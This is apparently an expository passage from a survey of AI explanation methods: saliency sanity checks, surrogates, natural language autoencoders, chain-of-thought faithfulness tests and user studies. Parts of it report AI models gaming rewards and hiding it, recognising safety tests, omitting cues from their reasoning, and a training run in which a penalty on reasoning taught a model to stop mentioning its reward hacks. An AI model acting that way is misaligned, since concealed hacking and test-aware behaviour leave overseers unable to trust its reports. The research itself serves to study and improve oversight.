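Suppose a language model received the toy patient's scores (+4 for the tongue bite, +1.5 for confusion, −2 for pallor) and wrote: "The bitten tongue was the main reason for suspecting a seizure, and the confusion supported it. Pallor, which often comes before a faint because blood pressure is falling, slightly reduced the likelihood." Most of this is right, but "slightly" understates the effect of pallor, whose score is half the size of the largest one and larger than the score for confusion. The remark about blood pressure comes from the language model's general knowledge, since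 the toy model has only a weight of −2 for pallor, but a reader would probably take it as part of the toy model's reasoning. The explanation also leaves out the starting value and the units.

A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the paragraph with the table. It can check that every feature appears, that each has the right direction and that "main reason" refers to the largest score. It can't check the remark about blood pressure, because the table has nothing to compare it with. A narrative written from a heatmap has this problem throughout, because the map only marks a location. The map may highlight part of a lung, but the claim that the model "detected cloudy tissue" there is added when the narrative is written.

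Any fault in the scores carries over into the prose. The three LIME-style fits to the toy model disagreed about whether confusion or pallor ranked second, but a language model would write an equally smooth paragraph from any of them. Making the prose smooth can also remove useful detail from sound evidence, as it probably did in Hong and Roth's simulation test.

### Turning internal activity into text

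The fourth approach skips the scores and starts from the numbers inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic for translating one such list into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

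1. Run a text through the original model and copy the activation at one token, in one layer.
2. Feed it to the first copy, the activation verbaliser, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only those passages to the second copy, the activation reconstructor, which outputs a list of numbers.
4. Compare the two lists. The reconstructor learns to bring its list closer to the original, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when the match is closer.

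With h for the original activation, z for the text and AR for the reconstructor, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

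The formula does not reward text for being readable or true. In some early runs, the text drifted into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to list what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries. The explanations therefore start as Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model, and training on the reconstruction score then changes them.

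### Checking the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the text was informative. Shuffling its passages, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the two copies were probably not passing information through a private code. On five tests with known answers, such as recovering a user's traits, the text became more informative during training, though on one Claude Opus 4.6's NLA improved only from 83% to 86%.

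Changing the text and observing the effect on the original model gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house", converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the new lines were garbled, but the text had clearly described something that affects the rhyme.

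The text also contains many false claims. For the couplet, it quoted phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of the text's claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about details. The errors tend to stay on topic. For example, the NLA's text for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for repeated themes.

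All of these figures measure the accuracy of claims about the input, which anyone can check against the prompt. An auditor wants claims about what the model was doing with that input, and no one has a similar accuracy figure for those.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA text referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

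In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and reused it, and an attribution graph of the kind Ameisen and colleagues drew supported that account. Both cases show the method at its best, suggesting hypotheses that the researchers could then confirm by other means.

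The most publicised use of NLAs, detecting when a model recognises a safety test, is harder to confirm. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and may not write that it has noticed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the NLA text showed signs of such recognition in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, where the model never wrote any suspicion, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

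These percentages depend on how many tokens are sampled. The researchers sampled 50 from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the text for any one of them referred to a test, so sampling more would raise the rates. In a blackmail test, they flagged fewer transcripts using the NLA than using the model's own written reasoning. The rates did move in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activity toward or away from test recognition. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would move the same way. The text may therefore reflect a difference between tests and real use without the model believing it is being tested.

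Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive was known. They gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive.

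### Does the text explain the activation or only identify it?

Šekrst and Geld mainly object to the training objective. A sentence can give the reconstructor enough information to identify and rebuild an activation even if it is wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half of this description may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the second half or replacing it with a false claim would not change the score.

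*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the MATS research programme, came close to running this experiment. It trained one NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the usual way and started another on deliberately false summaries. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, yet a Claude model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Reconstruction training had also made the ordinary NLA worse, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason the second NLA still scored well is that most of the information sits in the passage about the final token, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly. Opus 4.6's NLA is far more accurate than either of these, so the percentages don't carry over to it. But a high FVE can accompany almost entirely false text, which is still a serious problem for the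 score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether a reader can use the text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to pick a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. Scores run from 0%, the result with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. A language model reading the NLA text scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, while the same reader scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. Matching the text to the right conversation was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for the first model.

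Some independent results are favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference in activations between models trained to conceal a secret word and the original models. They recovered the word for most of the trained models. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, an NLA named a concept that the experimenter had weakly added to a model's activity 46% of the time, and never when nothing had been added. But in both cases the NLAs were identifying content, which Šekrst and Geld expect them to do well.

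The method is weak at identifying causes. Karvonen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Access to NLA text didn't improve the agent's predictions. When an edit did change the behaviour, the text usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

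Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the false claims directly. They used a language model as a judge to reward claims it could verify and penalise claims it could refute. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but it can't do the same for claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge can't verify them. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, worries that if developers rewarded models for having harmless-looking NLA text, the models might learn to satisfy the reader, and the text would lose its value for audits.

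### What prose adds and what it hides

A bar chart can show that confusion added 1.5 to the toy patient's score. Prose can add a reason, such as that confusion often follows a seizure. It can also make a comparison ("a faint would account for the pallor but not for the bitten tongue") and express doubt, all in a form readers already know how to use. But a model that consists of three weights contains no reasons, so the system has to get this material from somewhere else.

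Putting an explanation into words loses the relative weights of the inputs. "Mainly because of the tongue bite" fits scores of 4 and 1.5 as well as it fits scores of 1.6 and 1.5. Omissions are also harder to notice than in a chart, where an input with no effect can still have a labelled row. A sentence that doesn't mention pallor could mean that pallor had no effect, that nobody recorded it or that the writer ran out of room. Denamganaï found that when hints in a prompt had changed a model's answers, a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint.

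Tone is the subtlest problem, because a fluent sentence sounds equally sure whether or not it is reliable. The toy model gives one patient a seizure probability of 0.62 and another 0.99, and "this was most likely a seizure" fits both. A designer can fix this case by reserving "very likely" for probabilities above 0.9. Hedges a model learns by itself are less trustworthy. When Bazzani and Mossing applied their factual judge throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to refute. Claims in NLA text have no probabilities on which to base a hedge. The nearest substitute is how often a claim recurs at neighbouring tokens, which someone reading a single explanation can't see.

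## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, so researchers have to test it. They change the model, the input or the question, and check whether the explanation changes as it should. This is easy to do with the toy seizure model. If a developer swapped the weights on tongue bite and pallor, a faithful bar chart would show pallor at +4 and tongue bite at −2. A faulty program that drew the same bar for every sign present would produce the same chart before and after the swap, showing that the chart didn't depend on the weights.

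### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and measures at each stage how similar the new heatmap is to the original. The data-randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares the two networks' heatmaps. A heatmap that hardly changes in either test can't contain much information about what the network learned.

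Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the other two methods, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, to highlight the tiger cat's stripes. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had scored very well on other measures of quality.

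The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how each method's picture of a bird changes as the network's weights are randomized. The guided backpropagation picture looks much the same even when all the weights are random. The method sends gradients backwards through the network but blocks the negative ones, and the result is close to what an edge detector would draw. The cat's stripes may therefore have come mostly from the photograph. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which copies the image into the map, so the bird's outline stays visible throughout.

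### What a pass or a failure means

A method can fail randomization-based sanity checks and still do well on other tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared these checks with an occlusion test, which blurs parts of an image and measures whether the class score falls most for the parts the map rates highest. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test.

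Binder and colleagues found two reasons for the conflict. The first is the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches A and B of two maps:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, so with variances of 1 and a C₂ of 0.01, the second fraction is about 0.01/2.01, or 0.005. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a program that drew random dots would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why they pass.

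The second reason is that scrambling the later layers changes a network less than it seems to. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can use that patch, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy the signal past each layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. Since the model had barely changed, a faithful map of it should also have changed very little.

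Other researchers had already questioned individual results from these tests. Integrated gradients did badly in 2018 partly because Adebayo and colleagues had discarded the signs of its scores, and it passes when the signs are kept. Some methods pass or fail depending on the task. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether passing is even necessary, since a faithful method can have good reasons to produce similar maps after the model's weights are randomized. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the weights, but object to ranking or discarding methods on this test alone.

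Recent papers use the same test with different measurements. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of this criticism and instead checks whether the two maps rank the pixels in the same order and whether their edges run in the same directions.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a medical image classifier that produces its own map, shows why one measure isn't enough. After full scrambling, the hottest tenth of the patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, so the hot spots had moved about as much as they could. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, two maps of ten patches, each with a 2 in a different place and 1s everywhere else, have a cosine similarity of 0.92 even though their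 hottest patches are different.

The insertion test leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order from most to least important according to the heat map, and records the class score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should rise quickly. This checks the map against the model's output, which is closer to what a reader wants to know. However, a half-restored image is unlike the training images, so the network's response to it may not reflect how it treats whole images.

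### Different heatmaps for one prediction

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same output. For one eye scan in *qZACH-ViT*, methods based on gradients and occlusion marked a narrow region near the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the model's own map spread over a wider area. Sarpong and Commey cited low correlations between methods, which suggests that such cases are common.

Disagreement between maps doesn't show which one is wrong, or that any of them is. The toy patient's two charts ranked pallor differently because they used different units, and both were correct. For the eye scan, a developer could hide the narrow region and run the model again. If the prediction changed sharply, it depended on that region. If it barely changed, the rest of the scan was enough to produce it, and the narrow map had left out that evidence. An expert's outline of the disease wouldn't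 show which map matches the model, since the model may have used cues outside the outline.

A reader who sees only one map can't know that another method would have produced a different one. This gives some power to whoever chooses the method, who can easily pick the map that looks most sensible without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Surrogates with high fidelity

A surrogate is easier to test, because a program can compare its outputs directly with the model's. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines what a high fidelity score can miss. Using a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh trained a neural network and a linear model on the true costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The scores below are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score.

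| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with the network's predictions (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network with the true costs | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model with the true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with the true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitates the network closely but predicts costs less accurately than a linear model built without the network. The network outperformed a linear model because it could represent curves and interactions, which a linear surrogate can't copy. The 8% of variation that the surrogate misses can include all of that advantage.

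This doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model. If both are least-squares fits to the same cases, that can happen only when the network's errors follow a linear trend, which the surrogate copies. Here the trend would have to account for 0.11 of the network's 0.13 of unexplained variation. A better-trained network might well have produced a surrogate about as good as the plain model. TREPAN's trees, which can represent interactions, were more accurate than trees that C4.5 grew from the data, so a surrogate doesn't always lose the network's advantage.

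Eshbaugh's test on California house prices shows that a surrogate's fidelity to a network can stay the same while its accuracy relative to the network changes. Within the middle 80% of incomes, where Eshbaugh trained the models, fidelity was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the top tenth of incomes, fidelity was nearly identical, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 smaller than the network's. The network did badly on incomes it had not seen, and the cruder surrogate happened to do less badly. Neither result makes the surrogate a false account of the network, but someone who used it to learn what determines house prices could draw the wrong conclusions.

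A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs, as the rule about blood on the collar does. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of turning a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, into a readable model, using 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulations. It measures fidelity, or agreement with the forest's predictions, separately from whether the readable model uses the same variables as the forest.

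The best method depended on the measure. For predicting numbers, SLIM, which grows a tree with a small linear model at each endpoint, performed best overall on predictions. SIRUS and node harvest, which produce sets of weighted rules, were more like the forest in structure. For classification, inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest's trees and simplifies them, performed best overall on the benchmark datasets. In the simulations, however, the method that most closely reproduced the forest's use of variables simply picks the tree most similar to the others in the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

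The simulations allowed a further check, because the researchers knew which variables mattered. In one, only two of the 20 variables affect the outcome. A surrogate that uses a third variable misrepresents the data but may still describe the forest accurately, since the trees in a forest sometimes split on noise. A developer looking for faults would want to see that split, but a doctor trying to learn about the disease would be better off without it, so one score can't serve both.

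### Planting a cue

A written explanation has no outputs to compare with the model's, so researchers add a known cause to the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as "a colleague thinks this was a faint". If the answer changes from "seizure" to "faint", the cue probably caused the change, and an explanation that cites only the patient's pallor has left out a cause.

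Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts could distort a model's written reasoning without the model acknowledging their influence. Chen and colleagues found a similar failure in 2025 in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hints in its prompts in only 39% of cases.

Such percentages depend heavily on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* scored its own results in two ways. A Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a pipeline combining keyword patterns with another language model rated 82.6% as faithful. On hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. They ranked the models in much the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any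 single percentage. The paper also found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their final answers, so the result depends on which text the researchers score.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) sets a stricter standard for an admission. Under the older standard, a chain of thought passes if it notes that the user mentioned an answer and then argues for that answer as though it had reached it independently. The stricter standard requires the text to record a decision to act on the cue. The paper uses three rates:

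- The cue-following rate is the share of eligible responses, all to prompts with a cue, in which the answer follows the cue.
- The verbalised commitment rate is the share of those cue-following answers whose reasoning records the decision.
- The unverbalised adoption rate is the share of all eligible responses in which the answer follows the cue and the reasoning doesn't record the decision.

Suppose that 40 of 100 eligible responses follow the cue and that 30 of those record the decision. The rates are then 40%, 75% and 10%. If another model follows the cue only twice and never records the decision, its rates are 2%, 0% and 2%. Its commitment rate is much worse, but its reasoning leaves the cue's influence unstated in only 2 responses, compared with 10 for the first model. The adoption rate shows this difference, and the paper uses it for most of its analysis.

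Even the stricter standard checks only whether the text reports a decision, not whether the reasoning produced the answer. A passing result also applies only to the cues the researchers thought to plant.

The method may also be becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models fall for planted cues less often. When a model ignores the cue, there is no influence for its explanation to mention, so researchers can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

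### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose counterfactual simulation, in which a predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question. An earlier study by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the same method. Both studies compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation.

| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth |
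|---|---|---|
| Models explained | 18, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 |
| Original questions | Two-way choices about people and moral dilemmas, from seven datasets | Yes-or-no general knowledge questions from the StrategyQA dataset |
| Second questions | 7,000 pairings with similar cases, mostly real records differing in at most two features | Seven kinds of rewritten question |
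| Predictors | Five language models | A weaker and a stronger language model, and 28 people |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.8 to 10.8 points | About 15 points for the stronger model, 31 for the weaker, 2 for people |

Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor goes from 80% to 85%, the normalised gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. The average was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes cases, at 42.8%. Some of the shortfall is due to inconsistent models, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer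 would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the explanations.

The much larger gains for Hong and Roth's language models warrant some caution, because these models first had to judge whether they could infer an answer at all. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Unanswered questions presumably counted against it, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often once it had an explanation.

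The participants had to make a prediction every time. With the explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. But the explanations made them much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language model used as a stand-in for human readers also did poorly, matching the participants' predictions only about 60% of the time.

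The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion the model will apply again, and can mislead when it offers a plausible detail that doesn't determine the next answer. One explanation mentioned that a national programme gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to work out the model's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed a lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

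Mayne and colleagues found clearer failures, in which all five predictors were wrong, with 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle can't account for both choices, but the first explanation would have looked reasonable without the second question.

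In both studies, language models predicted another model better when they could read its explanations. It mattered little whether the explanation was reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards. In Hong and Roth's study, the stronger predictor gained 14.9 points from reasoning and 15.6 from justifications. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they replaced the explanations with reasoning traces. This similarity is surprising because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

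Only Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher in normalised gain across all five families. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning, so it can't come entirely from a model's access to its own reasoning trace.

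Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent but small, since explanations from outside models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. It could also have a simpler cause than introspection. A model that gives too much weight to cholesterol when it predicts heart disease may also tend to mention cholesterol when it explains heart disease, because both come from the same learned associations, and an outside model has different ones. Either way, most of what helps a predictor seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another model can write.

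### When training penalises admissions

The models in these two studies had no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open what would happen if a model had one, and a training run at Google offers some evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

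Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this comparison rests on two runs.

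An auditor who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. Google saw the problem because it also examined the solutions, which gave evidence of hacking that didn't depend on what the model wrote. Training could undermine tests of written explanations in the same way. Models trained to mention planted cues might learn to mention the kinds that researchers plant and keep omitting others.

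### Which explanations can fail a test

Each format makes some claims that a test could show to be false and others that these tests can't reach.

| Format | Result that would count against it | Claim that remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Hiding the hottest region hardly changes the score | Which property of that region the model used |
| Surrogate | The surrogate and the model give different outputs for the same case | That matching outputs come from the same steps |
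| Arguments for and against | Removing an attacking argument lowers the output | That the argument is true |
| Written reasons | The model's answer to a related case contradicts the stated reason | Background remarks, such as why confusion follows a seizure |

Surrogates are the easiest to test on outputs, because a program can compare their outputs with the model's on every new case. Their internal steps are much harder to check, as the unfaithful circuits in transcoders showed, and checking them requires interventions in the original model. Text generated from a model's activations is the hardest to verify, because most of its claims about the model's reasoning have no comparable check.

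Whether a written explanation can be tested depends mostly on its wording. "The overall picture suggested a seizure" implies nothing about any other patient, so no test could show it to be false. "Without the tongue bite, the output would have been 'not a seizure'" is just as easy to read, and a program can check it by running the model once more with that detail removed.

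## Experiments with members of the public

Tests on models can show that an explanation is accurate, but not how people will respond to it. To study that, researchers give people different explanations of the same outputs and compare their responses. The main difficulty is that changing an explanation's form usually changes its content too.

Suppose one group sees the toy seizure model's bar chart, another sees the "because" sentence, and both predict the model's output for new patients. The chart group will probably do better because the sentence leaves out the pallor, so the result wouldn't show whether bars are better than words. A fairer comparison would give the second group the sentence "The tongue bite added 4, the confusion added 1.5 and the pallor took away 2." Few experiments use a sentence like this.

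Two charts can also differ in content. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, point out that SHAP's waterfall and force plots show more than a plain bar chart, including the fact that the scores add up, but may be harder to read.

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) shows how much an explanation's content matters, using bar charts that differed in what the bars meant. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting a model's outputs, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. One chart showed only how strongly each feature supported the output. The other also showed features that counted against it. For the toy patient, the first chart would have no bar for pallor.

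With the fuller chart, everyone sensibly used the same strategy, which was to roughly add up the bars. With the simpler one, the students used three strategies. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values on the most important features, and some guessed each bar's direction from experience before adding the bars up. Others looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's actual values, which can't work reliably because a feature's importance depends on its value. A few students got confused and stopped using the explanation. An experimenter who compared the simpler chart with a complete sentence might have blamed these problems on charts in general.

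### One argument map shown as text and as a graph

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, separated form from content better than most studies. They had GPT-5.4 write an argument map for each puzzle, with statements that supported or opposed a conclusion, and produced both a text and a graph from that map. The text had headings and bullet points, like an ordinary chatbot answer. The graph showed each statement in a few words inside a box, with coloured lines for support and objection. Participants could hover over a box to read the full statement and could open or close branches. Both groups therefore had access to the same statements, but the graph group had to do more to read them in full.

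The 204 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each saw only one format and one kind of puzzle. The verbal puzzles included using a list of someone's activities that day to work out when they could have gone to a park, and using written clues to put seven objects in order. Each visual puzzle was a grid of shapes with one missing. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the AI's explanation and then gave a final answer. Ten of the explanations supported the right answer and five supported a wrong one.

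| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 points | about +11 points |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | about +3 points | +18.6 points |
| Made the right choice about the AI, over all puzzles | about +3 points | −16.5 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
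| Rating of mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The first four rows are in percentage points. The figures marked "about" follow from coefficients in the paper, which doesn't report any of these three differences as significant.

On verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-reliance and helped people correct the AI's errors, but only when the puzzles were hard. On hard puzzles, over-reliance fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2.

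Wang and colleagues describe this as better trust calibration, but the gain over all puzzles was small. Even on the hard puzzles, the share of correct decisions to accept or reject the AI's answer rose by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The graph seems to have made people more critical of the AI, which helps more when the AI is wrong more often. In this experiment, it was wrong a third of the time. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was wrong one time in ten, the extra rejections of right answers would cancel out the benefit.

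The graph clearly led to fewer right choices on visual puzzles, both easy and hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that it gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. Consistent with this, participants spent less time on each puzzle with the graph (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 with text) and rated it as more engaging and helpful. But a false feeling of understanding should make people accept too many answers, and about three-quarters of the fall in right choices came from rejecting correct ones. Many participants may instead have been unable to use the graph to check the answers.

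On both kinds of puzzle, the format with better performance received lower ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer the format that serves them worse, but no participant saw both formats, so nobody chose between them. The graph's low ratings on verbal puzzles may also partly reflect participants' opinion of the AI, since the graph made the AI's errors easier to see. One participant wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," and added that they then stopped trusting it.

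A short questionnaire also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much they like to think hard. The graph reduced over-reliance more among people who scored high, but it also made them reject more correct answers. When the researchers split the verbal group in half by score, over-reliance fell by 19.5 points in the high-scoring half, while the low-scoring half showed no reliable difference.

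### When a diagram fits the problem

Wang and colleagues draw on a 1987 paper by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon to explain the reversal. A diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's, because readers can see relationships they would otherwise have to work out and remember. In the puzzle about the park, each activity rules out some hours, and the lines in the graph lead from the activities to the hours that remain. A reader can follow the lines to find the one that is wrong.

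An argument graph doesn't match a grid of shapes in this way, because it turns the shapes into statements. The reader has to work out what each statement would look like and compare that with the picture. Participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself, as did 27% of those who had read the text version.

The theory fits the results, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it. Before running it, Wang and colleagues expected the graph to be less useful on visual puzzles, not harmful. The two sets of puzzles also differ in more than structure. The researchers found that invented or false evidence was especially common in the AI's explanations for visual puzzles, and they couldn't verify some claims about fine visual details. A stronger test would put the explanation directly on the grid and check whether the harm disappears.

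*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In one of the paper's networks, visiting a beach or using a certain sunscreen can cause an invented skin condition, which causes peeling. A genetic mutation also causes peeling, so learning that a patient has the mutation weakens peeling as evidence of the skin condition. People find this kind of reasoning hard even when they can see the diagram.

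The researchers wrote explanations that gave almost identical information in two forms. The text said, for example, that using the sunscreen "moderately increases" the probability of the condition. The visual version coloured the finding and the arrows from it the same shade of green, and used animations to trace each path. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to text, visuals, both or neither, and asked them multiple-choice questions. They made two versions of each network with different right answers, so that people couldn't score well using common sense alone.

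All three explanation groups did better than the group with only the diagram, but what they saw differed in content as well as form, so comparisons among the three are more informative. Adding visuals to text helped with questions about the paths by which a finding affects the probability, and adding text to visuals helped with questions about the size of that effect. The theory of fit would predict this, since a path is easy to see in a diagram, while "moderately" is easier to read as a word than as a shade of green. The group with both also saw everything twice, so repetition may account for part of its advantage.

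### Matching the information but not the effort

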